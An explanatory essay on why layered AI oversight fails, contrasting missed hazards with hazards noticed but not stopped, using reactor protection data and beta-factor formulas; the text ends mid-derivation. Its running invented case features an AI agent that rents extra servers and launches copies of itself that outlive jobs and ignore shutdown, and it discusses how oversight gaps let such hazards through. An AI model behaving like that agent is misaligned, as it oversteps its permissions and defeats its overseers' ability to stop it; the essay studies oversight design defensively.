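# Detection failures and response failures in layered AI oversight

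## What detection failures and response failures are

Several bodies watch over advanced AI systems. Developers test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards. Outside evaluators also run tests, usually by agreement with the developers. Some governments have technical institutes that examine new models, and regulators, courts and legislatures provide a further layer of oversight. The arrangement borrows an old idea from safety engineering, that a hazard which gets past one safeguard will probably run into another. It can fail either because all of these bodies miss a hazard or because some of them notice it but nobody stops it in time.

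An invented case shows the difference. A company has built an AI agent that manages cloud servers for business customers. On long jobs, the agent sometimes rents extra server space and starts a copy of itself there. The copy keeps running after the job ends, and the company's shutdown command doesn't reach it. The company's safety team, an outside evaluator, a government institute and a regulator all look at the agent before release.

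Suppose first that nobody notices the copying. The safety team's tests last an hour, and the copying starts only on jobs that run for most of a day. The evaluator borrows the company's test environment, which has the same one-hour limit. The institute has the agent for four days and uses them for questions about weapons. The regulator runs no tests and reads the other three reports, which are all clean, and the agent goes on sale.

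In a second version of the story, the safety team runs a longer test, finds the copies and tells the company's management, which could hold the release but goes ahead because a rival product comes out the same week. The evaluator also finds the copies, but its contract only allows it to write a report. The regulator reads and understands that report and has the legal power to forbid the sale, but its procedure requires thirty days' notice and the release is nine days away. A tester at the institute sees a charge for server time that she can't account for and dismisses it as a billing error. The agent goes on sale on the same day as in the first version, although three of the four bodies knew what was wrong with it.

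### The terms

An oversight layer is a body or system that can notice an AI hazard, act on it, or both. Many layers can do only one. The evaluator in the example can notice and report a hazard, while a court can usually act only on cases that others bring to it. A monitoring program that automatically halts a suspicious training run would do both.

A detection failure occurs when a layer does not register a hazard that is present. All four layers fail this way in the first version of the story. The term does not imply blame, since a one-hour test may have been a sensible choice given what the safety team knew.

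A response failure occurs when people have recognised a hazard but a layer does not act in time, because it lacks authority, time or the will to act. In the second version, the evaluator had no authority, the regulator had too little time and the company's management had no will to act.

Lack of authority is the easiest of these to find in existing arrangements. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them, and observes that different parties hold each. It says independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". Some government bodies are in a similar position. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a reporting system built around two American agencies: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and the Center for AI Standards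 and Innovation, which evaluates models. It concedes that neither agency currently has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents or to enforce such a requirement.

Late notice and slow action look alike from outside, so time needs a more careful definition. The response window runs from the first usable signal to the point when action would be too late. If the window was long enough but a layer registered the signal only near its end, detection failed. If the layer registered the signal at once but even its fastest procedure would have overrun the window, as with the regulator's thirty days, the response failed for lack of time. The two failures can compound each other. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, warn that containment may not work if an AI system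 gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

Lack of will covers cases where the people responsible for a layer understood the hazard and could have stopped it that day but didn't, usually because stopping it meant giving something up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer must sacrifice to make a system safe, most often some of its performance, and points out that a higher tax gives developers more reason to proceed unsafely. The paper applies the term to technical safety methods, but delaying a release is the same sort of sacrifice.

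The tester with the unexplained charge did register something, so hers isn't quite a detection failure, but she never recognised a hazard, so it isn't a response failure either. It is an escalation failure, in which a layer registers a signal but misjudges it or does not pass it to someone able to act. Escalation failures should be counted separately because they are easily mistaken for either of the other two. The Harvard professor Max Bazerman gives a personal example in Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014). While he was an expert in a court case, someone pressed him to alter his testimony. He realised that he might have been looking at witness tampering only six weeks later, when he read that another expert had reported the same pressure. He asks, "Did I not notice or did I notice and not act?" and says that in many such cases the answer is somewhere between the two. Something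 similar happened at OpenAI, where, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

Other writers describe much the same three stages. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises a scheme by Michael Watkins and Bazerman that divides the handling of foreseeable business disasters into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Somani and colleagues sort preparations for losing control of an AI system into detection, escalation and containment. They find escalation poorly specified, with no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) identifies a related gap in developers' own policies, which have clear internal triggers for single categories of hazard but lack triggers and response protocols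 for mixed cases, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control and then fails to improve itself any further. The invented server agent is roughly such a case, and a tester who encountered it would have little written guidance on whom to call.

Nuclear engineers make a similar distinction between detecting a problem and acting on it when they study reactor protection systems, the equipment that shuts down a reactor when something goes wrong. Preckshot's 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, distinguishes accidents in which the sensors give anomalous readings from accidents to which the protective equipment does not respond. A reactor can thus go unprotected because no instrument registered the condition, or because the shutdown equipment failed to act on a good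 signal, for example because a control rod jammed. The parallel with AI oversight is loose in one respect, since people overseeing an AI can also fail to respond because they lack the will to act, which has no counterpart in reactor hardware.

### Why independence matters

Using four layers where one might do is redundant, and the argument for redundancy is strong on its own. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes a classic paper by Martin Landau, in which he argues that reliability multiplies as safeguards are added one by one.

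Suppose that each of four layers misses one hazard in ten, a rate chosen for illustration that doesn't describe any real overseer. If the failures are independent, so that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the next no more likely, all four miss the same hazard in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of cases, or once in 10,000. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the layers always miss the same hazards, so all four miss together once in ten and are no better than a single layer. Dung and Mai do the same calculation with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases under independence, and once in ten under perfect correlation.

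Real layers presumably fall between these extremes, but even a modest shared weakness makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose one hazard in a hundred has some feature that blinds all four layers, such as appearing only on day-long jobs, and every other miss is independent. The four layers then fail together slightly more than once in a hundred cases, about a hundred times as often as the independent figure. Adding more layers with the same blind spot, even dozens of them, barely changes this. Engineers call the failure of two or more supposedly separate safeguards from one shared cause a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's archive, gives the general rule that no amount of redundancy can bring the probability of failure below the probability of the common-cause failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position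 7-19* (2024) lists identical designs, identical copies of software and shared resources among the conditions that make digital safety systems vulnerable to common-cause failure.

Extra layers can still be worth adding. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) criticise programme managers who assume that a redundant component halves the probability of failure, which requires independence and so rarely holds, but they add that the second component does in general reduce the risk. How much it helps depends on what it shares with the existing components, so a mediocre layer can be the better choice. Suppose four layers always fail together, one time in ten. Adding a fifth that fails half the time, but independently of the rest, cuts the joint failure rate to one in twenty. A fifth layer that fails only one time in ten, but always alongside the others, leaves the rate unchanged. Dung and Mai apply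 the same reasoning to research and would often prioritise less reliable techniques over better ones if their weaknesses are different.

The best-known model of layered safety, the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, tends to hide this. It depicts each barrier against harm as a slice with holes in it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they happen to line up. In the first version of the invented case, the evaluator's hole lined up with the safety team's not by chance but because the evaluator had borrowed the safety team's test environment.

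### Frequency, correlation and dependence on a single body

Asking whether AI oversight is weaker at detection or at response can mean asking any of three questions: how often a typical layer fails at each task, how much the layers' failures coincide, or whether more than one layer can perform the task at all. Detection may be weaker on one of these questions and response on another.

A made-up example shows the difference between detection failures and response failures. Suppose an AI system has four layers of oversight, each with the power to halt it. Each layer misses 20% of hazards, independently of the others. Each also fails to halt the system for 5% of the hazards it detects, and these are always the same hazards for all four layers. At any one layer, detection is four times as likely to fail as response. But all four layers miss the same hazard only once in 625 cases (0.2⁴ = 0.0016),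 while all four fail to act on a detected hazard once in 20, so response failures defeat the oversight as a whole about thirty times as often as detection failures.

If three of the four bodies lose the power to halt, the remaining body still fails to act on 5% of recognised hazards, so response as a whole still fails once in 20. The rate is the same as before, but correlation no longer explains it, because correlation requires at least two bodies. The halting power is now a single point of failure, a function that only one body can perform, so the whole response fails if that body does. Engineers sometimes conflate the two ideas. *Common cause failures*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, describes common-cause failure as attacking redundancy "by creating a single point of failure". That is a fair account of the effect, but the remedies differ. When four bodies hold back for one shared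 reason, someone has to remove that reason or bring in a body it doesn't affect. If only one body can act, a second needs the same power and should not share the first one's reasons for holding back.

The frequency of each kind of failure is also hard to measure. In a response failure, somebody recognised the hazard, which tends to produce memos, emails and test reports. A hazard that every layer missed produces no paperwork until it does harm, and perhaps not even then. Any tally of known incidents will therefore tend to overstate response failures relative to detection failures.

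### Why the answer matters

The kind of failure determines which repairs are worthwhile. In the first version of the server agent's story, a fifth evaluator with its own day-long test would probably have caught the copies. In the second version, a fifth evaluator would have sent management another report when it had already read two. Extra evaluators help when hazards are being missed, but they do little when nobody can or will act on the findings. Mehta thinks the field has leaned toward discovery so far. He argues that researchers have built increasingly sophisticated evaluations and early-warning indicators, but have done much less to get findings to people who can produce a fix while it is still useful.

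The two repairs partly overlap. Better detection can fix a response failure caused by lack of time, because an evaluator who finds the copies a month earlier gives the regulator its thirty days. A company may also find several separate warnings harder to dismiss than one. An expected response failure can, in turn, cause a detection failure. Bazerman says in the Harvard Gazette piece that busy people who suspect more information would only bring bad news often "just don't learn more". A safety team that expects management to ship the product regardless has little reason to run the day-long test, and if it skips the test for that reason, the record will show only a detection failure. Still, stronger powers can't replace detection. Even if the regulator could have forbidden the sale within an hour, the first version would have ended the same way, because all three reports were clean and the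 regulator would have had no reason to use that power.

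## Sensing and shutdown failures in reactor protection systems

Nuclear plants keep detailed records of how their safety equipment fails, and these records separate faults in sensing a problem from faults in shutting the reactor down. American plants report serious faults to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and from the 1980s an industry database collected the smaller ones. Engineers at a national laboratory in Idaho analysed both for the Commission in the NUREG/CR-5500 studies, which have separate volumes for different manufacturers. Each volume estimates how likely a reactor's protection system is to fail when the reactor needs to shut down, and how much each part contributes to that risk.

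### From a pressure reading to the control rods

In a reactor built by General Electric, four sensors measure the pressure, one in each of four channels labelled A to D. In each channel, a device called a trip unit compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the pressure is over the limit, the trip unit produces a shutdown signal by cutting the current to a relay, an electrically operated switch. Because the relay normally carries current, a power cut in the channel also produces a shutdown signal.

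Channels A and C feed one half of the trip logic, and channels B and D feed the other. Each half trips on a signal from either of its channels, but the reactor shuts down only when both halves trip. The system can therefore shut down the reactor even with one dead sensor, and a single false alarm isn't enough to trigger a shutdown.

The logic then cuts the current to small solenoid valves called scram pilot valves ("scram" is the industry's word for a rapid shutdown). Each control rod has two of these valves. The rods stop the nuclear reaction once they are inside the core. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1999) uses Peach Bottom Unit 2 as its model plant, which has 185 rods, each with its own hydraulic control unit. When both pilot valves in a unit release, air escapes from two larger valves, which open and let stored water push the rod up into the core. If the pilot valves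 stick, two backup valves can empty the air line that serves all the rods. The backup valves need electrical power, so a power cut disables them.

In a reactor protection system, the sensor channels detect a hazard, and the valves and rods perform the actuation, the physical or legal act that stops it. The trip logic passes the signal from the sensors to the valves and rods, so a fault there is closest to an escalation failure.

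### Estimating a failure that never happened

General Electric reactors had 1,277 unplanned shutdowns between 1984 and 1995, and the protection system worked every time. That is too few shutdowns to establish how rare a very rare failure is. Eide and colleagues first applied a standard statistical convention that treats zero failures as half a failure. This gave about 390 failures per million demands (occasions when the system has to act), which they thought was probably much too high.

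Individual components had failed, though, so the analysts built a fault tree. A fault tree starts from the unwanted event, in this case a third or more of the rods failing to enter the core, and works backwards through the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The analysts reviewed about 7,000 fault records to estimate how often each type of component fails. After adding common-cause failures, they calculated that the whole system would fail 5.8 times per million demands, or about once in 170,000, with a 90% uncertainty range from 1.8 to 14 per million.

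Common-cause failures make up more than 99.9% of that figure, and the pressure sensors show why. One sensor fails about 57 times in a million demands. If sensors failed independently, the chance of losing both sensors in one half of the logic would be about 0.0065 per million. Eide and colleagues estimate that the chance of a shared cause producing a blocking failure of the sensors is 4.9 per million, roughly 750 times higher.

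### Adding an operator

That calculation assumes that only the automatic system can shut the reactor down. In practice, an operator in the control room can also do so by hand, and Eide and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming the operator fails one time in a hundred. The table gives failures per million demands, with each stage's share of the total in brackets. The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

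| Stage (General Electric) | Automatic system alone | With an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor channels | 3.4 (58%) | 0.14 (5%) |
| Trip logic | 0.38 (6%) | 0.38 (14%) |
| Hydraulic control units | 1.9 (32%) | 1.9 (71%) |
| Control rods and drives | 0.25 (4%) | 0.25 (10%) |
| Whole system | 5.8 | 2.6 |

The operator removes nearly all the risk from the sensor channels but almost none from anywhere else. Pressing the button can make up for sensors that failed to register high pressure, but it can't free a stuck valve. The valves' share of the total risk rises from 32% to 71% only because the other risks have shrunk, and the valves themselves are no less reliable than before.

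Even in the sensor channels, the operator reduces the risk by a factor of about 24, although a one-in-a-hundred failure rate would suggest a factor of 100. The reduction is smaller because the manual signal has to pass through relays in the channels and the trip logic to reach the valves. The study estimates a 0.11-in-a-million chance that a common-cause failure disables enough channel relays to block the signal, which accounts for most of the remaining risk of 0.14 in a million.

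The same reasoning would apply to an outside evaluator who catches hazards that an AI developer's own tests miss, but who relies on the developer to halt the system. The evaluator and the developer would both miss the same hazard less often, so most of the remaining failures would be cases in which the developer knew about the hazard but the system kept running.

The 58% share for sensing also depends on a simplification in the fault tree, which includes only two kinds of trip signal, high pressure and low water level. Almost any upset that calls for a shutdown should set off at least three. When Eide and colleagues modelled three signals, the channels' share without an operator fell to about 35%. Adding a different kind of measurement has much the same effect as adding an operator, since both give the system another way to detect the problem.

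### When the operator depends on the same instruments

The results for Westinghouse reactors are less clear-cut. The control rods hang above the core and drop into it when the power to their drives is cut off. Sensors again feed several channels, which feed two parallel sets of logic circuits, called trains. In each train, a single circuit board called an undervoltage driver card sends the signal to open a trip breaker, a large switch on the power supply to the rod drives. Opening either breaker is enough to shut down the reactor.

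In *Reliability Study*, the volume on these reactors, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) reviewed about 15,000 records and estimated that the automatic system fails 22 times per million demands.

| Stage (Westinghouse) | Automatic system alone | With an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor channels | 5.1 (24%) | 2.6 (47%) |
| Logic trains | 13 (63%) | 0.13 (2%) |
| Trip breakers | 1.6 (8%) | 1.6 (29%) |
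| Control rods and drives | 1.2 (6%) | 1.2 (22%) |
| Whole system | 22 | 5.5 |

Without the operator, the largest contributor is the joint failure of the two driver cards, at 46.1% of the total. The sensors and logic detect the problem, but the shutdown signal never reaches the working breakers, so this is neither a sensing failure nor an actuation failure. The operator's manual switch bypasses the driver cards, which cuts the logic trains' contribution by a factor of a hundred.

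The estimate for the driver cards is based on little evidence. The analysts knew of only one case, in 1989, in which both cards in a plant had failed together. Maintenance work had damaged them while the reactor was shut down, and staff found the damage before restarting it. The analysts therefore left the case out of the main calculation and derived the estimate from the general pattern of joint failures in Westinghouse protection systems.

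The results for the sensor channels are quite different from those in the General Electric calculation. Adding the operator only halves the channels' contribution, and their share of the total rises from 24% to 47%, nearly as large as the 51% for the breakers and rods together. The difference comes mainly from Eide and colleagues' assumption that a Westinghouse operator fails one time in a hundred if the trip signals appear in the control room, but half the time if most of them are missing. An operator who relies on the same faulty instruments has less reason to press the button.

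The channels' share of the remaining risk depends heavily on this assumption. If the Westinghouse operator failed one time in a hundred regardless of the signals, the channels would contribute about 2% of that risk, and the breakers and rods about 94%. If the General Electric operator failed half the time when the sensors failed, the channels' share there would be about 40% instead of 5%. One in a hundred was a typical value in plants' own risk assessments, and neither study measured how operators behave when their instruments fail. A second observer thus shifts the remaining risk towards actuation only to the extent that the observer has a separate source of information. Roughly like the Westinghouse operator with a blank panel, a regulator who reads only the developer's test reports has no such source.

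The Westinghouse study also shows that better sensing can achieve little if the main weakness is in a later stage. Some plants had replaced part of the equipment in their channels with Eagle-21, a digital system that monitors itself and reports most of its own faults almost at once. The channels' contribution fell from 5.1 to 3.1 per million, but the total fell only from 22 to 20 because the driver cards were unchanged.

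### Combustion Engineering reactors

A third manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, built reactors with several arrangements for cutting power to the control rods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives results for four groups of plants, based on about 2,400 fault records from 1984 to 1998. Without an operator, the estimates are between 6.5 and 7.5 failures per million demands. Common-cause failures again contribute about 99% of the risk.

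The benefit of adding an operator varies far more. In one group it cuts the risk by 78%, from 7.2 to 1.6 per million, but in Group 1, which has the oldest-style arrangement, by only about 13%, from 6.5 to 5.7. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's full study, relays in most of the plants open separate circuit breakers, which cut the power to the rods. Group 1 has no such breakers, and the relays themselves interrupt the power to the magnetic clutches that hold the rods up. Joint failure of those relays is the main risk in Group 1, and adding an operator probably helps little there because the manual signal also relies on them.

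The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes 80% of common-cause events across all manufacturers' protection systems to ordinary wear or to components drifting outside their specifications. Design and manufacturing faults account for 7%, and human errors in operation, maintenance and procedures for 6%. The components had typically deteriorated without failing completely. In the Combustion Engineering plants, staff found nearly all component failures through tests or routine inspections, and only two came to light when a reactor needed to shut down.

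### The failures at Salem and Browns Ferry

The low figures for Westinghouse trip breakers date from after a major repair. In February 1983, the breakers at Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, twice failed to open on a valid automatic signal. A trip breaker has two coils, either of which can open it. The undervoltage coil should open the breaker when its current stops, and the shunt trip coil opens it when it receives current. At the time, the automatic system controlled only the undervoltage coils, and the shunt trip coils worked only when an operator used the manual switch.

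On 25 February, the automatic system sent a shutdown signal, but the undervoltage coils failed to open either breaker. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had failed in the same way on 22 February. That time, an operator had used the manual switch at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so the reactor had shut down as expected. The operator's prompt backup had hidden the failure of the automatic system, and plant staff restarted the reactor with the fault still there.

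Sensing worked on both days, so extra sensors would not have helped. The repair gave the automatic signal a second, different way to trip the breakers. It now energises the shunt trip coil as well as cutting the current to the undervoltage coil. Eide and colleagues conclude that the Salem failures would not have happened with this arrangement. Plants also improved their breaker testing and maintenance. The estimated failure probability of a single Westinghouse breaker fell from 4,000 per million demands in data up to 1982 to 290 per million in data from 1984–1995. The estimate for both breakers failing together fell from 200 per million without the automatic shunt trip to 1.6 per million with it.

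The repair also changed which part of the system was weakest. A risk assessment for the Seabrook reactor that did not include the automatic shunt trip had attributed 92% of the risk of shutdown failure to the trip breakers. By 1998 they contributed 8% of a much smaller total, and the driver cards had become the main concern. An assessment of which stage fails most can go out of date as soon as someone acts on it.

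An earlier failure, at the General Electric reactor Browns Ferry Unit 3 in 1980, was also in the actuation stage. Operators manually ordered a routine shutdown, and 76 of the 185 control rods failed to insert fully. Each rod had its own hydraulic control unit, but to move into the core, a rod has to push water out of its drive mechanism, and the water from all the drives empties into a shared reservoir. Because of a drainage problem, part of that reservoir was already too full to take all the water.

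Salem and Browns Ferry are not enough to show that actuation fails more often than sensing, because reactor records can miss detection failures. Both volumes by Eide and colleagues report no complete channel failures during unplanned shutdowns, but they add that some could have gone unidentified because the records often don't make clear which signals each channel should have produced.

### What the shutdown rule required

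After these events, the Commission required plants to have additional equipment in case the main protection system fails. The rule, 10 CFR 50.62, concerns "anticipated transients without scram", which are fairly ordinary upsets in which the reactor should shut down but doesn't.

The requirements vary with the type of reactor. Westinghouse plants need separate equipment that turns off the turbine and starts an auxiliary supply of cooling water, which limits the damage without inserting the control rods. Combustion Engineering plants need the same equipment and a second system for cutting power to the rods. General Electric plants need a second way to insert the rods, with its own air-release valves. They must also be able to stop the pumps that circulate water through the core, which reduces the reactor's power, and to inject a boron solution, which can stop the reaction without the rods.

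The rule requires the added shutdown equipment to be diverse from the main system, meaning it must work differently, so that a single design fault or worn part is less likely to disable both. But the requirement applies only from the sensor output onward, so the main system and the backup may use the same sensors. A second system for inserting the rods also depends on the same rods. The rule therefore protects better against a repeat of Salem, where the shutdown order reached a faulty breaker, than against a fault that disables shared sensors.

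Risk estimates for General Electric plants suggest that the main source of risk in their protection systems can appear to be either signals or machinery, depending on which shared parts the analysts include. In the review by Eide and colleagues, the Oyster Creek estimate gives credit for the second means of inserting the rods, and joint failures of the rods and the scram valves account for over 99% of the remaining risk. In the Hatch estimate, electrical failures on the signal side account for over 99%. The two assessments used different models, so the plants themselves may have differed less than these figures suggest.

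Eide and colleagues include only the main protection system in their calculations, not the equipment added under the rule. Their figures therefore don't give the chance that a reactor would have no protection at all.

### Are sensors more correlated than valves?

A stage's share of the total risk doesn't measure how correlated its failures are, because it also depends on how often each component fails and how many must fail together before the stage does. In the General Electric data, a single scram pilot valve fails about twelve times as often as a single pressure sensor, so the valves could contribute heavily to the total even if their failures were only weakly correlated.

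A more direct measure divides the probability of joint failure by the probability that one component fails. For a pair of components, this ratio is the beta factor, the share of one component's failures whose cause also disables the other. The next table gives the ratio for several components in the study by Eide and colleagues, counting only joint failures that would block the function concerned. Probabilities are per million demands.

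| Component | Joint failure | One fails | Joint failure probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | Two or more of four | 57 | 4.9 | 0.09 |
| Water-level sensor | Two or more of four | 770 | 71 | 0.09 |
| Relay | Two or more of four | 19 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Relay | Four or more of eight | 19 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Relay | Six or more | 19 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| Control rod and drive | A third or more of 185 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
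| Scram pilot valve | A third or more of 370, and both backup valves | 700 | 1.7 | 0.002 |

These ratios depend heavily on how many components must fail together to count as a joint failure. Sensors look nearly forty times as correlated as scram valves, but for a joint failure, a cause has to disable only two pressure sensors, compared with more than a hundred pilot valves and both backups. The relays are the same type of component in all three rows, with the same failure rate, yet their ratio falls from 0.07 to 0.006 as the number that must fail together rises from two to six. When the threshold is two or more out of four for both, relays have almost the same ratio as sensors.

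The Westinghouse figures don't support a clear ranking either. The ratio is about 0.04 for mechanical failure of both trip breakers. For pressure sensors, it is about 0.02 when all four channels are in service and three must fail, and about 0.06 when staff have taken one channel out of service for testing and two of the remaining three must fail. Both are ordinary operating conditions, so sensor failures can be either more or less correlated than breaker failures, depending on whether a channel is being tested.

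Some of the similarity between components also comes from the method. Joint failures are rare, so the analysts began with an average pattern drawn from many components and adjusted it with the data they had on each one. Where the data were sparse, the estimate stayed close to the average. In the General Electric study, the estimates for sensors and relays started from one average and those for valves and rods from another, so a close match between sensors and relays is less surprising.

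The General Electric record includes major common-cause events in both sensing and shutdown equipment. Of about 140 confirmed or possible events, only one involved the complete failure of every component in a group, and those components were pressure sensors. That event happened in 1987. The most extensive event happened in 1984 and involved scram pilot valves. An unsuitable sealing material that tended to stick affected 183 of the 187 valves at one plant, though the analysts treated each valve as only partly failed. Similar but smaller events followed in 1994, but the 1984 event is the main reason joint valve failures contribute so much to the estimated risk. Plants have to test a tenth of their control rods every four months, and Eide and colleagues believe this helped staff find such faults while they were still developing.

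## How to calculate joint failure at each stage

The reactor studies could estimate rare joint failures because they had thousands of records of single components failing. AI oversight has no comparable records, so any calculation has to start from invented numbers, but it can still show which quantities matter most. Few people who recommend layered protection attempt such a calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) begins its discussion of layered security with the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

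### The two-stage formula

In this section, detectors are the bodies that look for hazards, and responders are the bodies that can stop an AI system. One body may be both. Each detector misses a given hazard with probability *d*. The beta factor, *b*, is the share of those misses whose cause makes every detector miss the hazard at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the beta factor to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and think it is perhaps the most widely used approach across industries.

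All *n* detectors can miss the same hazard in two ways. The shared cause may strike, which has probability *bd*. Otherwise each detector has to miss for reasons of its own, which has probability (1 − *b*)*d* for one detector and that figure multiplied by itself *n* times for all of them. Adding the two gives the probability that detection fails as a whole:

D = bd + ((1 − b)d)ⁿ

Response has the same form. Each of *m* responders fails to act on a recognised hazard with probability *r*, and a share *c* of those failures has a cause that holds back every responder:

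R = cr + ((1 − c)r)ᵐ

To join the stages, assume that every alarm reaches every responder and that any one responder can stop the hazard alone. The hazard then gets through if all the detectors miss it, or if at least one notices it and no responder acts:

Total failure = D + (1 − D)R

In an invented example, four detectors each miss 30% of hazards, and 10% of those misses have a shared cause. Two responders each fail to act on 30% of recognised hazards, and 40% of those failures have a shared cause.

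- D = 0.1 × 0.3 + (0.9 × 0.3)⁴ = 0.030 + 0.005 = 0.035
- R = 0.4 × 0.3 + (0.6 × 0.3)² = 0.120 + 0.032 = 0.152
- Total failure = 0.035 + 0.965 × 0.152 = 0.182

So 18.2% of hazards get through, and somebody noticed about four-fifths of those. A single detector is exactly as unreliable as a single responder here, so the two stages' failure rates differ because of the number of bodies at each stage and the betas. If both betas were zero, all four detectors would miss 0.8% of hazards, while both responders would fail on 9%, because there are only two of them.

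Adding the two terms is a shortcut that works best when failures are rare. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection at a particle accelerator, defines each barrier's own failure probability more strictly, as its chance of failing when the shared cause is absent. In the example, with each body still failing 30% of the time overall, this definition gives 18.7% instead of 18.2%, a difference too small to matter when the inputs are invented.

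*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of automatic checks on AI agents, proposes a more intuitive measure than the beta factor, which is the number of fully independent layers that would produce the same joint failure rate. When all the layers have the same failure rate, this number is the logarithm of the joint rate divided by the logarithm of the single-layer rate. The four detectors in the example are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, and the two responders to 1.6. Eight detectors would be equivalent to only 2.9.

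When failures are correlated, one known failure also changes the estimates for the other bodies. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how nuclear analysts update a risk estimate after finding a broken component. They raise the failure estimates for its counterparts if the cause might be shared, and leave them unchanged if they know the fault is confined to that component. In the example, a responder's probability of failure rises from 30% to 51% once the other responder has failed for unknown reasons.

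### Which repairs help

The next table gives the percentage of hazards that get through after each of four changes. The middle column uses the betas from the example, and the last column swaps them, so that detectors share 40% of their failures and responders only 10%.

| Change | Detection beta 0.1, response beta 0.4 | Detection beta 0.4, response beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 21.1 |
| Eight detectors instead of four | 17.8 | 21.1 |
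| Three responders instead of two | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Half the detection beta | 17.1 | 16.0 |
| Half the response beta | 14.9 | 20.6 |

Halving a beta makes bodies fail for the same reason less often, without making any single body more reliable. Each responder, for example, still fails to act three times in ten. With the original betas, halving the responders' beta is the most useful of the four changes, and doubling the number of detectors is the least useful.

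Swapping the betas reverses much of this. The detectors now jointly miss 12.1% of hazards and the responders jointly fail on 10.3%, so detection is the weaker stage, and halving the detection beta becomes the best repair. Adding detectors still barely helps, because the shared cause would make them fail too. Adding a third responder helps much more, even though response is now the stronger stage, because there are only two responders and they mostly fail for separate reasons. An extra detector or responder therefore doesn't always help most at the weaker stage.

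Nobody has measured the betas that determine which column is closer to real oversight, and engineering practice is only a rough guide. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment. It gives betas of 1% to 10% for both sensors and final elements such as valves, and 0.5% to 5% for the logic between them. The standard therefore gives no general reason to expect failures in sensing to be more or less correlated than failures in actuation. An older checklist, from 1987, has a maximum of about 30%, still below the 40% in the example. It gives procedures more weight than any other factor, including physical separation and similarity of design. Neither checklist was built for institutions, but overseers who follow the same procedures and answer to the same political leaders could share more of their failures than two valves do.

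An analyst also has to decide which bodies belong in the same group. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make the same decision about reactor parts. According to one NRC report, the parts in a group are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Standard models then treat everything in the group as interchangeable, as Bäckström and colleagues point out. A developer and a regulator are not interchangeable. The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. Nuclear analysts often use the alpha-factor model instead, which has separate parameters for two components failing together, three failing together and so on. It would suit AI oversight better in principle, but it needs even more data.

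### Alarms that stay where they are, and single responders

So far we have assumed that every alarm reaches every responder. Suppose instead that each body acts only on what it detects itself. If a body misses 30% of hazards and fails to act on 30% of those it detects, it fails to stop 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of them. Four such bodies, failing independently, would all fail on 6.8% of hazards. If they shared their alarms, the figure would be 1.6%. Sharing helps because a body that notices a hazard but is unwilling to stop it may alert another that would stop it but hasn't noticed it.

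Suppose the two responders in the main example are among the four detectors, and nobody passes on an alarm. The other two detectors then contribute nothing, however good they are. Under the stricter calculation, total failure rises from 18.7% to 30.1%.

Most real arrangements probably fall somewhere between perfect sharing and none because of escalation failures, which a third term can represent. If one detected hazard in ten never reaches anyone able to act, total failure in the main example rises from 18.2% to 26.4%. This change is much larger than the one from doubling the number of detectors, and a clear rule about whom to call may be enough to prevent it.

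If only one body can act, it is a single point of failure and the response beta has no effect. With *m* = 1, the formula becomes *cr* + (1 − *c*)*r*, which equals *r* for any *c*. In the example, total failure would be 32.5%. A second responder reduces it to 12.2% if the two fail independently and to 18.2% with the example's beta of 0.4. If the second responder holds back for exactly the same reasons as the first, total failure stays at 32.5%.

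### Hazards of unequal difficulty

The beta factor suggests a specific shared cause, such as a borrowed test environment. Separate layers can also fail together without one, because some hazards are harder to notice than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Designers of critical systems such as flight controls had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. They hoped the versions would fail independently, as hardware parts were often assumed to do.

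Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who might write the program. For each possible input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of that population whose program would give a wrong answer. An easy input has a θ near zero, and a difficult one has a higher θ. If two versions are picked at random, both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs gives:

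Probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

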